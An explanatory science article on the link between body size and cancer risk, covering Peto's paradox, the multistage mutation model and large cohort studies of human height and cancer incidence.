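# Why taller people and larger dogs get more cancer

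## Body size, cell number and the puzzle of cancer

Cancer is a disease of multicellular animals in which some of the body's cells divide without control and invade other tissues. It can begin with a single cell, so a larger body, which has more cells, would seem more likely to develop it. Data on people and dogs fit that expectation. *The real war on cancer* (Nunney, 2012) cites a pooled analysis of 11 large studies in which overall cancer risk rose by about 10% in men and 14% in women for every additional 10 cm of height. It also reproduces death records for 82 dog breeds, in which cancer accounts for a much smaller share of deaths among small breeds than among breeds of 30 to 40 kg and above.

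Elephants do not fit the pattern of larger bodies getting more cancer. Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017), in *Peto's Paradox*, estimate that cancer causes about 5% of elephant deaths in zoos, compared with a risk of 11 to 25% in the human population. The elephant weighs 4,800 kg and its closest living relative, the rock hyrax, weighs 3.6 kg, yet Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, puts the frequency of cancer in both animals at about 4.5%. If an elephant's cells were as likely to turn cancerous as a hyrax's, the elephant would have over a thousand times the hyrax's risk, even before accounting for its longer life.

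### How a cell turns cancerous, and what prevents it

Each time a human cell divides, it copies about six billion base pairs of DNA and makes some mistakes. Uncorrected mistakes pass to all the cell's descendants. Vincze and colleagues (2022) note in *Cancer risk across mammals* that most do no harm. A few are driver mutations, which move a cell one step towards cancer, for instance by disabling a gene that holds back division. One driver mutation is rarely enough to cause cancer. In the multistage model, a cancer starts when one cell has collected a full set of them. Nunney, Maley and colleagues (2015), in *Peto's paradox and the promise of comparative oncology*, put the number needed at two to eight, depending on the tissue.

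The best evidence for this slow accumulation of mutations is the way cancer risk rises with age. Peto, Roe and colleagues (1975), in *Cancer and ageing in mice and men*, cite figures from Birmingham in England showing that a man of 65 had a 1 in 14 chance of developing cancer in the next five years, compared with 1 in 700 for a man of 25. If one mutation were enough to cause cancer, and such mutations occurred at a steady rate, the yearly risk would stay roughly flat through adult life. If a cell needs several mutations, the proportion of cells carrying any one of them rises slowly with age, and the proportion carrying all of them rises very steeply, like the product of those proportions.

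Peto and colleagues tested whether old bodies are more vulnerable to cancer for some other reason, such as a failing immune system. They painted the skin of 950 mice twice a week with benzpyrene, a chemical that causes skin cancer, starting at 10, 25, 40 or 55 weeks of age. After the same number of weeks of exposure, mice first painted when older were no more likely to have a tumour than those first painted when young. At least for this chemical and this tissue, age raised the risk only through longer exposure.

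Cancer suppression is everything in a body that stops cells from turning cancerous or removes those that do. Tumour suppressor genes keep a cell from dividing when it shouldn't. Because a cell carries two copies of each gene, mutations usually have to disable both before this control fails. Telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, shorten as a cell divides, which limits how many times it can divide unless it makes telomerase, the enzyme that restores them. DNA repair corrects damage before it becomes a lasting mutation. Frank (2016), in *The nature of cancer research*, describes how the structure of constantly renewing tissues also helps. Most cell division in these tissues happens in short-lived lines of cells that die out before they can gather many changes, while the long-lived stem cells behind them divide rarely.

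When these fail, a damaged cell can still destroy itself. The gene TP53 is needed to trigger this process, called apoptosis, and people who inherit one defective copy have a lifetime cancer risk of about 90%, according to Tollis and colleagues. Finally, the immune system can remove the cell. People with suppressed immune systems get more of some cancers, but Peto and colleagues pointed to a strain of mice that lacked a full complement of T cells, a type of immune cell, yet had no appreciable excess of spontaneous tumours. The immune system's contribution to preventing cancer is therefore less clear than that of TP53.

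### Peto's man and mouse

Richard Peto, an epidemiologist at Oxford, put numbers on the puzzle in 1977 in *Epidemiology, multistage models, and short-term mutagenicity tests*. A man has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and usually lives at least 30 times as long. Yet Peto observed that the two species seem to have much the same chance of developing a carcinoma, the kind of cancer that grows from the skin and the linings of organs. He asked whether human stem cells could really be "1 billion or 1 trillion times more 'cancer proof'" than those of a mouse, and found it hard to believe. The range probably comes from how cancer rates rise with age. Many human cancer rates rise in proportion to between the fourth and sixth power of age, and multiplying 1,000 by 30 to the fourth power gives roughly a billion, while using the sixth power gives roughly a trillion.

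The comparison is a loose one. It holds over a lifetime and not year by year, since a mouse fits its whole risk into two or three years. Nor do the two species get the same cancers. Most human cancers of old age are carcinomas, while mice tend to develop lymphomas and sarcomas, which arise in blood-forming and connective tissue. Still, an expected gap of a billionfold leaves a great deal of room for loose measurement. Biologists now call the mismatch Peto's paradox: large, long-lived species do not have the far higher cancer rates that their cell numbers would predict. (Peto himself thought "Doll's dilemma" or "Cairns' conundrum" a fairer name, after two earlier researchers who had stressed the problem.)

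Peto supposed that something that evolved along with large bodies and long lives also happened to suppress cancer. Nunney objects that there is no reason a by-product would lower the risk per cell by just the amount needed to keep the overall risk constant. He favours natural selection as the explanation. As a species evolves towards larger size, more of its members die of cancer before they have finished breeding. Any inherited variant that strengthens suppression then leaves more offspring and spreads, until early cancer is rare again and selection for suppression weakens. This process does little to prevent cancer after breeding age, which is when most cancers occur. Stronger suppression also requires repair and immune defence, which use energy that an animal could put into growth or young. A mouse gains little from it because a predator will probably eat the mouse within the year.

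The change required may be much smaller than Peto's figures in the billions suggest. A cell must collect several mutations to become cancerous, and a modest cut in the mutation rate makes each one less likely, so the reductions in risk multiply. Nunney and colleagues cite models in which a threefold cut in the mutation rate, or one or two extra tumour suppressor genes, would offset a thousandfold increase in the number of cells. These figures are rough, because the models leave out the tendency of partly mutated cells to multiply faster than their neighbours, but they make the required change much less implausible.

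The usual explanation for the paradox is that larger species evolved stronger cancer suppression, but this remains a hypothesis. The most common example is elephants, which have 20 copies of the TP53 gene where humans have one. In experiments, their cells destroyed themselves more readily after radiation. However, whales do not have these extra copies, and large animals differ from small ones in other ways that might matter. For example, their slower metabolism produces fewer of the by-products that damage DNA. Researchers also disagree about how complete the paradox is. Lynch reports a 2025 analysis in which larger species had somewhat more cancer, though less than their size would suggest.

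If the hypothesis is right, it explains why taller people get more cancer even though elephants do not get more than smaller species. Selection adjusts the defences of a species as a whole. Individual variation aside, a man of 190 cm therefore has the same tumour suppression as a man of 170 cm, but he has more cells that could become cancerous. The same reasoning applies to large and small dogs, provided that breeders changed their size too quickly for suppression to evolve with it.

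### Ways of measuring cancer risk

Researchers measure cancer rates by incidence or mortality. Incidence is the proportion of people of a given age who develop cancer in a given period, such as a year, and mortality is the proportion who die of it. Mortality is much lower than incidence when doctors cure many patients or when a cancer seldom kills. The link between height and cancer seems to be similar by either measure, as Green and colleagues (2011) found in *Height and cancer incidence in the Million Women Study* when they pooled studies of both kinds from four regions.

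To compare two groups, epidemiologists divide the rate in one by the rate in the other. A hazard ratio is such a quotient, statistically adjusted for other factors the researchers recorded, such as age, smoking and weight. A hazard ratio of 1.10 per 10 cm of height means that people 10 cm taller develop cancer at a 10% higher rate, other recorded factors being equal. The ratio compounds, so a difference of 20 cm corresponds to 1.10 times 1.10, or 1.21. Because researchers can adjust only for what they measured, a hazard ratio for height may still include the effect of an unrecorded factor, such as childhood diet.

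Relative figures like these don't show how common the disease is, so absolute risk is also needed. *Adult height in relation to risk of cancer* reports both for 22.8 million Korean adults. After adjustment for age, sex, smoking and other factors, the tallest fifth had a hazard ratio of 1.28 against the shortest fifth, a rise of 28%. The unadjusted rates were 7.01 and 5.80 new cancers per 1,000 people per year, a ratio of 1.21 and a difference of about one case a year for every 830 people. For lung cancer alone the hazard ratio was slightly higher, at 1.31, but the rates were 0.65 and 0.56 per 1,000, a difference of only about one case a year for every 11,000 people.

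Records of animals often don't allow this, because nobody knows how many animals were alive at each age. Researchers then have only a list of deaths and their causes, from which they calculate the cancer mortality share, the proportion of all deaths in a group that cancer causes. This share also depends on how many animals die of other causes. The painted mice illustrate the problem, although the experimenters counted tumours rather than deaths. Of the mice first exposed at 10 weeks of age, 79% developed a tumour of the size that the experimenters counted, compared with 32% of those first exposed at 55 weeks. The rates among living mice were nearly the same in both groups, but many of the older mice died of something else before developing such a tumour. The two percentages alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the younger mice were far more susceptible.

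The same problem applies to dogs, since large breeds live about two years less than average-sized ones and fewer of them reach the ages at which cancer is common. Comparing the share of deaths due to cancer can therefore hide part of the effect of size. The 5% figure for elephants is also a share of deaths, so it would fall if zoo elephants began to die more often of some other disease.

### How height came into the question

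Before the 1980s, most research on human size and cancer looked at body weight, and the results were somewhat contradictory. Weight is a poor guide to the number of cells in a body because when adults gain fat, mostly their existing cells get larger. Height is a better guide because size differences that arise during growth usually reflect differences in cell number. In 1988, Demetrius Albanes and colleagues reported that taller adults had a significantly higher overall risk of cancer. Two years later, Albanes and Taylor found height effects in a range of cancers, including those of the breast, prostate, colon and pancreas.

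Also in 1988, Albanes and Winick suggested in *Are cell number and cell proliferation risk factors for cancer?* that cancer risk is proportional to the number of proliferating cells, which depends on how many cells a body has and how fast they divide. They based this partly on evidence that rodents on restricted food develop far fewer tumours, and that restriction early in life leaves their organs with permanently fewer cells. Their paper was the origin of the cell-number hypothesis for height, the claim that size raises cancer risk because a bigger body has more cells that can mutate.

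The rodent evidence supports the idea that more cells mean more cancer less firmly than it might appear. An underfed young animal has fewer cells than a well-fed one, but it also differs in other ways, any of which could protect it. Green and colleagues raise a similar possibility for people, whose adult height reflects childhood nutrition and infections as well as genes, and who may differ in their levels of growth hormones. On this indirect-effect hypothesis, something else raises both height and cancer risk, and the additional cells do not contribute to the risk.

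No one has fully worked out how the number of stem cells in each organ varies with height, as *Body height and the excess cancer risk in men* acknowledges, although it favours an explanation based on cell division. Cell division cannot fully explain cancer risk even within one body. Frank points out that the linings of the small and large intestines both divide throughout life, yet cancer is common in the large intestine and rare in the small. Albanes and Winick's proposal does, however, make a numerical prediction that can be checked. If risk is proportional to the number of dividing cells, a person with 10% more of them, dividing at the same rate, should have about 10% more cancer.

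## What the multistage model predicts within one species

Albanes and Winick's prediction also follows from the multistage model. Nunney (2024), in *The effect of body size and inbreeding on cancer mortality*, gives the model's simplest form:

p = C(ukT)^M

Here p is the probability that an animal develops a particular cancer by the age of T years. If T is the animal's lifespan, p is its lifetime risk. C is the number of cells that could start the cancer, and M is the number of driver mutations a cell needs to become cancerous. The mutation rate, u, is the chance that a cell acquires a given driver mutation each time it divides. The division rate, k, is the number of times a cell divides in a year, so a cell has divided kT times by age T.

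### How the equation works

By age T, a single cell has divided kT times, and each division had a small chance, u, of producing a given driver mutation. The chance that the cell carries that mutation is therefore about ukT. If the mutations occur independently, the chance that it carries all M of them is about (ukT)^M. One such cell is enough to start a cancer, and the body has C cells in which this could happen, so the risk for the whole body is about C times the risk for one cell.

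Calabrese and Shibata (2010), in *A simple algebraic cancer equation*, derived nearly the same formula, for teaching, and applied it to the colon. The lining of the colon consists of about 15 million pits called crypts, and a few stem cells maintain each one. Calabrese and Shibata assumed eight stem cells per crypt, one division every four days, six driver mutations, and a 3 in a million chance of acquiring each mutation at any division. By age 100, a stem cell would have divided about 9,100 times and would have a 2.7% chance of carrying any given driver mutation. Its chance of carrying all six would be roughly 1 in 2.5 billion. Across 120 million stem cells, the risk would be about 5%, which is close to the actual risk of colon cancer.

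This match doesn't confirm the model. The number of stem cells in a human crypt and the number of driver mutations are both uncertain, so Calabrese and Shibata chose values that fitted the cancer records. A lower mutation rate with five driver mutations and 40 stem cells per crypt also fitted them. The example does show that ordinary rates of mutation and division could be enough to produce cancer as often as it occurs in old age.

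In the equation, risk rises much faster with the number of divisions per cell than with the number of cells. C is outside the brackets, so doubling the number of cells doubles the risk. The division rate and the lifespan are inside the brackets, so doubling the number of divisions per cell multiplies the risk by 2^M, which is 4 if a cancer needs two driver mutations and 64 if it needs six. Extra divisions make every required mutation more likely in every cell, whereas an extra cell adds only one more place where the full set could occur. In the colon example, a person with twice as many crypts would have twice the risk, but a 100-year-old has accumulated about 64 times the risk of a 50-year-old.

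Researchers estimated M from the effect of age long before they could sequence tumour genes. If the total risk by age T rises as T to the power M, the yearly risk rises as T to the power M − 1. A graph of the logarithm of the death rate against the logarithm of age is then a straight line with a slope of M − 1. In 1953, as Nunney recounts, C. O. Nordling found a slope of about 6 for carcinomas in men, which implies seven mutations. A year later Peter Armitage and Richard Doll found slopes of 5 to 6 for several cancers, including those of the stomach, colon and pancreas. The incidence of retinoblastoma, a cancer of the growing retina in young children, fits a model with only two mutations.

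### From height to cell number

In *Size matters*, Nunney (2018) used the equation to predict how much more cancer taller people would get if they differed from shorter people only in their number of cells. For two people of the same age, u, k, T and M are then equal and cancel out, so the ratio of their risks is the ratio of their cell numbers. The prediction therefore doesn't need most of the quantities that Calabrese and Shibata had to guess. The ratio is also the same at every age, so it can be compared directly with the hazard ratios that epidemiologists report.

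The prediction also depends on how cell number changes with height. Nunney assumed that cell number rises as height to some power b. If b were 1, a person 10% taller would have 10% more cells. If tall people were exact enlargements of short ones, b would be 3 and that person would have 33% more. For real adults, b falls in between because tall people are narrower for their height. *Scaling of human body composition to stature* (Heymsfield, Gallagher and colleagues, 2007) notes that Adolphe Quetelet reported in 1835 that adult weight rises with the square of height, which is the basis of the body mass index. Nunney used fat-free body mass as a stand-in for cell number and took values of b from the 2007 study, 2.05 for women and 1.86 for men.

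For two people whose heights lie 5 cm above and 5 cm below an average height of h, the predicted ratio of their risks is:

((h + 5)/(h − 5))^b

Nunney used an average height of 162 cm for women and 175 cm for men. Going from 5 cm below average to 5 cm above it should raise cancer risk by about 13% in women, since (167/157)^2.05 is about 1.13, and by about 11% in men, since (180/170)^1.86 is about 1.11. These figures are close to what large cohort studies have found. By the same formula, the 190 cm man in the earlier comparison should have 23% more risk than the 170 cm man.

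The prediction changes little with the estimate of b, provided that b is estimated separately for men and women. In his 2012 paper, Nunney used 2.17 for women and 1.78 for men, which would give 14% and 11%. *Allometric fat mass index and alanine aminotransferase*, which draws on the UK Biobank health study, puts the exponent for men's lean mass at 1.81 after adjusting for fat, which also gives 11%. *Effect of Constitution on Mass of Individual Organs* (Müller, Langemann and colleagues, 2011) gives a much higher value, 3.08, which would raise the prediction to about 20%, but this value was calculated for men and women together. The men in the sample had about a third more lean mass than the women but were only 7% taller, so combining the sexes makes lean mass seem to rise more steeply with height than it does within either sex.

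Some organs increase in mass more steeply with height than others. Müller and colleagues measured organs by magnetic resonance imaging and found that the mass of the brain rose with height to the power 0.92, the kidneys 1.36, the liver 1.92 and the spleen 3.39. Nunney treats 1 and 3 as rough limits for b. An organ with a b of 1 should have about 6% more cancer for each additional 10 cm of height, and an organ with a b of 3 should have 19% more in men and 20% more in women. Because this range is wide, the result for any one cancer is a weak test. A stronger test is whether nearly all cancers fall within the range, because tissues differ greatly in the number of driver mutations and the speed of cell division, and on this hypothesis neither should change the effect of height.

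An effect well above 20% would need further explanation. Calabrese and Shibata took one reported result, a 1.8-fold difference in colon cancer risk between the tallest and shortest fifths of women, and inferred that the tallest women had 80% more crypts. But even with a b of 3, the two groups would have to differ in height by about 32 cm to have such different numbers of cells. That is far more than the expected difference between fifths of a population, so either the reported difference in risk was too large or cell number was not its only cause.

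### Faster cell division in taller people

One possible addition is that taller people's cells divide slightly faster. Taller adults tend to have more insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1), a hormone that drives growth and cell division, in their blood. If division rates differ, they no longer cancel out, and the ratio of the two people's risks becomes:

(cells in the taller person / cells in the shorter person) × (division rate in the taller person / division rate in the shorter person)^M

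Because the model raises the cell division rate to the power M, a difference in that rate too small to notice in the laboratory could visibly affect cancer rates. Nunney's example is melanoma, a skin cancer. Skin covers a surface, so he gives it a b of 1.5, which predicts a 9% rise in risk per 10 cm of height. The studies he pooled showed a 24% rise. Cells would have to divide only 2 to 3% faster for each extra 10 cm of height to account for the gap, assuming that melanoma needs four to six driver mutations. With six, dividing 2% faster multiplies the risk by 1.02 to the power 6, or about 1.13, and 1.09 times 1.13 is about 1.23.

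Calabrese and Shibata calculated that if cells divided 10% faster throughout life, the risk of colon cancer would rise about 1.8-fold, assuming the cancer needs six mutations. The effect was smaller when the faster division began at age 40, because the cells then had fewer years to accumulate the extra mutations.

This amplification also makes the cell-number hypothesis harder to confirm. With six driver mutations, 2% faster division would raise risk by 13%, the same increase Nunney predicts for women from cell number alone. A match between the predicted and observed rise in overall cancer therefore does not rule out a contribution from faster division. Comparing cancers that need different numbers of driver mutations (M) is more informative. If only cell number matters, the effect of height should not depend on M. If division is 2% faster in every tissue, it should add 4% to the risk of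 a cancer that needs two driver mutations and 15% to the risk of one that needs seven. Nunney expects the cancers with the highest M to arise in large tissues that divide throughout life, such as the skin.

### Why taller people should not have stronger cancer suppression

The height prediction also assumes that tall people are no better protected against cancer than short people. Nunney expects this because members of one species interbreed and so share a gene pool. Suppose a gene variant that improves DNA repair arises in a tall man. Each of his children has an even chance of inheriting it, mostly regardless of which of his height genes they inherit, and his descendants will have children with people of all heights. After enough generations, the variant should be about as common among short people as among tall ones, even if it spread mainly because it saved tall people from early cancer.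 People still differ in their protection, but this doesn't affect the height prediction as long as the differences are unrelated to height.

Separate species do not exchange genes, so a variant that spreads through one stays there. Larger species can therefore evolve a lower u or a higher M than smaller ones. Under the equation, one or two extra tumour suppressor genes could be enough to offset a thousandfold increase in cells. In Nunney's *Resolving Peto's paradox* (2020), each additional gene adds two driver mutations to those required for cancer, one for each copy of the gene. In the colon example, a stem cell has a 2.7% chance of carrying a given driver mutation by the age of 100, so requiring two more would cut the risk more than a thousandfold.

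Nunney allows two exceptions to the rule that large and small members of a species are equally protected against cancer. One is a species divided into separate populations that seldom interbreed, because a population that evolved larger bodies could also evolve stronger cancer suppression. Dog breeds are also partly isolated from one another, so the argument applies to them only if suppression has not changed since breeders separated them.

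The other exception would be a gene variant that makes people taller and also protects them from cancer. Nunney considers this unlikely on current data. The best-documented gene that seems to affect both traits works in the opposite direction. People with Laron syndrome, whose bodies do not respond normally to growth hormone, are very short and get unusually little cancer. Variants that raise or lower height and cancer risk together would exaggerate the effect of cell number, and this would be one form of the indirect-effect hypothesis.

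### What the equation leaves out

Multiplying one cell's risk by the number of cells works only when a cancer is rare. If a cancer affected 40% of animals, doubling their cells would raise the figure to 64%, not 80%, because many of the additional cancers would arise in animals that already had one. Cancer as a whole is not rare, so Nunney treats the overall risk as the sum of the risks of many cancers that are individually rare. Hazard ratios largely avoid the problem because, at each age, they compare only people who have not yet developed the disease.

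The equation also leaves out clonal expansion, the faster multiplication of partly mutated cells. If a cell with three driver mutations grows into a clone of 100 cells, a fourth mutation becomes 100 times as likely to occur in one of them. Nunney suggests allowing for this by increasing the rates of the later mutations. This would change estimates of M and absolute risk, but it would affect the height prediction only if clones grew at different rates in tall and short people.

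For simplicity, the model also assumes that u and k stay constant throughout life, although cells divide much faster in a growing child than in an adult. *Mathematical bridge between epidemiological and molecular data on cancer and beyond* (2025) extends the classical equations to let mutation rates vary with age and to give some mutated cells a growth advantage. For height, the extra divisions needed to build a larger body matter little. Producing 13% more cells takes less than a fifth of an additional round of division per cell, compared with the thousands of rounds that follow in a tissue like the lining of the colon.

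Probably the most doubtful assumption is that body mass can stand in for the number of cells at risk. Muscle made up nearly half of the lean mass of the people Müller and colleagues measured, yet cancer seldom starts in muscle. Most cancers start in the linings of organs, whose stem cells make up a tiny part of the body's mass. *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling* cites estimates from mice and humans in which the number of colon crypts rises in proportion to body size, but a pattern across species need not hold between a short person and a tall one. An error in this assumption would change the prediction only moderately, since 10 cm is a small fraction of a person's height. If the number of cells at risk rose with height to the power 1.5 instead of 2, the predicted increase for men would fall from 12% to 9%.

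## Cohort studies of height and cancer in people

Nunney predicted that each additional 10 cm of height would raise cancer risk by about 13% in women and 11% in men. This is hard to test because adults of the same sex do not differ much in height. In the British Million Women Study, the average height was 160.9 cm, and roughly two-thirds of the women were within 6.4 cm of it. Differences in cell number should therefore put most women's risk within a tenth of the risk at average height. Only very large studies can distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

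### How a cohort study isolates height

In a cohort study, researchers recruit a large group of people without cancer, record their height and other characteristics, and follow them for years to see who develops the disease. They often get the diagnoses from national cancer registers. Because they record height first, the illness cannot have influenced it. People also reach their full height between the ages of 20 and 30, decades before most cancers appear.

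Researchers usually analyze these studies with Cox regression. Each time a participant develops cancer, the method compares that person's height with the heights of participants who had reached the same point without it. If height made no difference, the people with cancer would be no taller on average than the others. The method combines thousands of these comparisons into one hazard ratio.

Tall and short people also differ in other ways that affect cancer risk. In the Million Women Study, 23% of the shortest women smoked and 25% were obese, compared with 19% and 12% of the tallest. But the tallest women were more likely to have no children, which raises the risk of breast cancer. Cox regression can adjust for such factors, in effect by comparing women who are alike in them. In *Height and cancer incidence in the Million Women Study*, Jane Green and colleagues found that cancer risk rose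 by 14% per 10 cm when they adjusted only for age and region. The figure was 16% when they also adjusted for wealth, smoking, alcohol, weight, exercise and three aspects of reproductive history, so these factors had made the effect of height look slightly smaller than it was.

### Results from the main cohorts

The Million Women Study recruited 1,297,124 women between 1996 and 2001, when they were 56 on average, and 97,376 of them developed cancer over about nine years. The women reported their own heights, and Green and colleagues corrected for errors using doctors' later measurements of 3,762 of them. Cancer risk rose 16% for every 10 cm of height, with a 95% confidence interval (the range that allows for chance) of 14 to 17%. The tallest group was 21 cm taller than the shortest on average and had 37% more cancer. Half of the cancers were breast cancers, but the rise was still 15% per 10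 cm without them.

Green and colleagues also pooled 11 studies in an analysis that Nunney cites in his 2012 paper. For each extra 10 cm of height, cancer risk rose by 10% in men, 15% in women and 14% overall. Nunney gives the overall figure as the figure for women. Without the Million Women Study, the increase for women fell to 13%, and the difference between the sexes could have been due to chance.

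The effects were somewhat smaller in two American cohorts. In *Attained height, sex, and risk of cancer at different anatomic sites*, Kabat, Kim and colleagues (2014) followed 288,683 men and 192,514 women in the NIH-AARP Diet and Health Study for about ten years. Risk rose by 5% per 10 cm in men and 8% in women. In *Adult stature and risk of cancer at different anatomic sites*, Kabat, Anderson and colleagues followed 144,701 postmenopausal women whose height the Women's Health Initiative had measured. Follow-up lasted about 12 years, and the ASCO Post gives the rise in that cohort as 13%.

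*Pooled cohort study on height and risk of cancer and cancer death* (Wirén, Häggström and colleagues, 2013) combined seven cohorts from Norway, Sweden and Austria. Health workers had measured the height of all 585,928 participants, of whom 38,862 developed cancer. Each additional 5 cm of height was associated with a 7% higher risk of cancer in women and a 4% higher risk in men, or about 14% and 8% per 10 cm. *The association between body height and cancer* (Krieg, Roderburg and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 784,192 outpatients in Germany and found corresponding increases of 11% and 6%.

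In the largest cohort study, *Adult height in relation to risk of cancer*, Yoon Jin Choi and colleagues used Korean national health insurance records to follow 22.8 million adults for about five years, during which 765,651 developed cancer. Their results, reported per 5 cm of height, correspond to a rise in cancer risk of about 23% in women and 10% in men per 10 cm. In *A growing link*, a commentary on the Korean results, Giovannucci (2019) describes the relationship between height and cancer as fairly linear and notes that it appears in different ethnic groups and in both sexes.

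| Study | People | Rise per 10 cm, women | Rise per 10 cm, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues, Million Women Study | 1.3 million | 16% | – |
| Kabat and colleagues, Women's Health Initiative | 144,701 | 13% | – |
| Kabat and colleagues, NIH-AARP | 481,197 | 8% | 5% |
| Wirén and colleagues | 585,928 | 14% | 8% |
| Krieg and colleagues | 784,192 | 11% | 6% |
| Choi and colleagues | 22.8 million | 23% | 10% |
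| Nunney's prediction | | 13% | 11% |

*Does insulin-like growth factor moderate the association between height and risk* found a much weaker link, with statistically significant increases of only about 2 to 6% per 10 cm. The researchers adjusted for many factors, including waist circumference, and this may have removed part of the effect of height. In Korea, the tallest fifth had larger waists than the shortest fifth (82 cm compared with 78 cm), even though their body mass index was slightly lower. Adjusting for waist circumference therefore means comparing slim tall people with stouter short people.

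### The Swedish study of 2025

The most detailed results for individual cancers come from Sweden. In *Body height and the excess cancer risk in men*, published in August 2025, Cecilia Radkiewicz and colleagues collected the heights of 6,156,659 adults from military conscription, antenatal clinic and passport records. They linked these people to the national cancer register, which covers more than 95% of cases. The study excluded breast, prostate and other sex-specific cancers. Over an average of 19 years, the group had 285,778 cancers of the remaining types.

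Radkiewicz and colleagues adjusted for year of birth and education and calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 39 cancer sites. Taller people had a significantly higher risk at 27 of them. Each additional 10 cm of height was associated with a 31% higher risk of melanoma, 27% for acute myeloid leukaemia, 23% for kidney cancer and 18% for colon cancer, but a 6% lower risk of stomach cancer. The 39 sites include both lung cancer as a whole and four of its subtypes, all with raised risks, so the count of 27 slightly overstates how widespread the effect is. Counting lung cancer once gives 23 of 35.

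The data had two main weaknesses. Many heights came from passports, where people report their own height, often rounded to the nearest 10 cm. Such rounding tends to weaken a real association rather than create a false one. The registers also lacked information on smoking, alcohol and weight for most participants, which matters a lot for cancers of the lung, mouth and throat.

### Why men get more cancer

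Men had a higher risk than women at 33 of the 39 sites. Smoking, drinking and exposure to harmful substances at work explain part of this, but men also have higher rates of many cancers that have little to do with these factors. The men were 14 cm taller than the women on average, so Radkiewicz and colleagues asked how much of the difference in risk was due to height.

They used mediation analysis, which splits the total effect of one factor into the part that works through a second factor and the part that does not. The total effect is the difference in cancer-free survival between men and women. The indirect effect, which works through height, is the difference between men at their actual heights and the same men if they had women's heights. Since no one can observe the same men at different heights, the researchers estimate their risk from how cancer varies with height among real people.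 The proportion explained is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

| Cancer | Hazard ratio per 10 cm | Men compared with women | The same, adjusted for height | Proportion explained by height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 802% |
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 1.27 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 155% |
| Colon | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 128% |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 1.16 | 1.47 | 1.21 | 47% |
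| Kidney | 1.23 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 41% |
| Urinary tract, excluding kidney | 1.10 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 5% |
| Larynx | 1.02 | 6.08 | 5.94 | 0.5% |

The proportion explained by height exceeds 100% when height and other differences between the sexes affect risk in opposite directions. With a hazard ratio of 1.31 per 10 cm, an additional 14 cm should give men about 46% more melanoma than women, but they had only 6% more. Something else must lower men's risk, and the height-adjusted ratio of 0.73 means that men had 27% less melanoma than women of the same height. The effect of height is therefore several times larger than the net difference between the sexes. Dividing by that small difference also makes the proportion imprecise, with a confidence interval from 439% to 1,166%.

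At the other extreme, men have six times women's risk of cancer of the larynx, which is strongly linked to smoking and alcohol, and height explains almost none of the difference. Averaging the percentages for individual cancers would not show how much of men's overall excess risk is due to height. Radkiewicz and colleagues left out 11 cancer sites where women had a higher risk than men or taller people had a lower risk than shorter people, because the proportion of men's excess risk explained by height is meaningless for those sites.

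Other researchers have estimated that height explains about a third of men's overall excess cancer risk. Roland Walter and colleagues followed more than 65,000 Americans aged 50 to 76 and found that height accounted for 33.8% of men's excess risk of cancers that affect both sexes, according to The ASCO Post's *Height Differences May Explain Excess Cancer Risk for Men*. More than 35 lifestyle and medical factors explained only 23.1%, according to The ASCO Post's *some excess cancer risk in men may be related to greater height*. Nunney gets a similar share from the equation, which predicts 17% more cancer in men from a 13 cm height difference, whereas the actual excess is about 35 to 55%.

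Nunney's 17% includes only the extra cells that come with men's greater height, but men also have more lean tissue than women of the same height. If the number of cells at risk rose in proportion to total lean mass, which Müller and colleagues found to be about a third greater in men, cell number alone would predict nearly all of the lower estimate of men's excess cancer. But much of the extra tissue is muscle, where cancer seldom starts, so 17% is probably the more accurate prediction.

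### Observed and predicted effects

To test his prediction, Nunney pooled data from the Million Women Study, the NIH-AARP cohort, Wirén and colleagues, and a smaller Korean cohort that Sung and colleagues described in 2009. He gave more weight to the more precise results. For each additional 10 cm of height, cancer risk rose by 12% in women, where he had predicted 13%, and by 9% in men, where he had predicted 11%.

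The averages fit the prediction well, but the individual cohorts differ more than chance would explain. The confidence interval for women is 6 to 10% in the NIH-AARP cohort and 14 to 17% in the Million Women Study. The fit therefore depends partly on which cohorts are averaged. The 23% rise among Korean women, which Choi and colleagues published after Nunney's analysis, is well above the prediction. The results for men in the table are all slightly below it.

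Individual cancers provide another test, since the risk of nearly all of them should rise by about 6 to 20% per 10 cm of height. In Nunney's pooled data, risk rose significantly with height for 18 of 23 cancer types, and only melanoma and thyroid cancer had average increases above that range.

The Swedish results fit the prediction less closely. Of the 35 separate cancers, 17 had hazard ratios between 1.06 and 1.20, nine were higher and nine were lower. Many of these estimates are imprecise because the cancers are rare. The whole confidence interval was above that range only for melanoma and other skin cancers, and below it only for cancers of the stomach, liver, pharynx and some parts of the mouth. Most cancers are therefore compatible with the prediction, but the rarer ones support it only weakly because they are also compatible with quite different effects.

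### Cancers that rise more than predicted

Melanoma risk rises strongly with height in most of the cohorts. The increase per 10 cm was 32% in the Million Women Study and 31% in Sweden, far above the 9% that Nunney predicts for skin. Nunney proposes faster cell division as the explanation, but tall people might also have more moles or spend more time in the sun. Wirén and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 2,083 women with melanoma in which adjusting for physical appearance and sun exposure did not change the effect of height. This makes sun exposure a less likely explanation, at least for women.

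Thyroid cancer is a weaker exception because the results vary so much between countries. In Nunney's pooled data, the increase in risk per 10 cm of height was 54% for Korean women but 3% for American women. The 2019 Korean study also found a large increase, about 39% for both sexes together. In Sweden the increase was 20% for the common forms, which is at the top of the expected range. Ultrasound can find small thyroid tumours that would never have caused symptoms, so people who have more check-ups appear to get more thyroid cancer. Taller Koreans were more likely to live in cities, where they may have had more check-ups, although Choi and colleagues did not test this.

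Breast cancer fits the prediction overall, but perhaps not in younger women. According to the equation, height should have the same effect at every age. Wirén and colleagues found that risk rose by 11% per 5 cm of height for breast cancers diagnosed after age 60, but found no increase for those diagnosed before 50. The younger group included 1,855 cases, and the upper limit of its confidence interval was a 2% rise, below the 6% or so that cell number predicts. The Million Women Study provides little check on this result because most of the women in it were too old.

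### Cancers with little or no rise

In Nunney's pooled data, five cancers showed no significant increase with height: pancreatic, oesophageal, stomach, cervical, and mouth and pharynx (which he counted as one type). Larger studies have found that pancreatic cancer does increase with height, by 11% per 10 cm in Sweden. For the other four, the link with height remains weak or inconsistent. In Korea, all four were more common in the tallest fifth of people than in the shortest fifth, but only by 8 to 11%.

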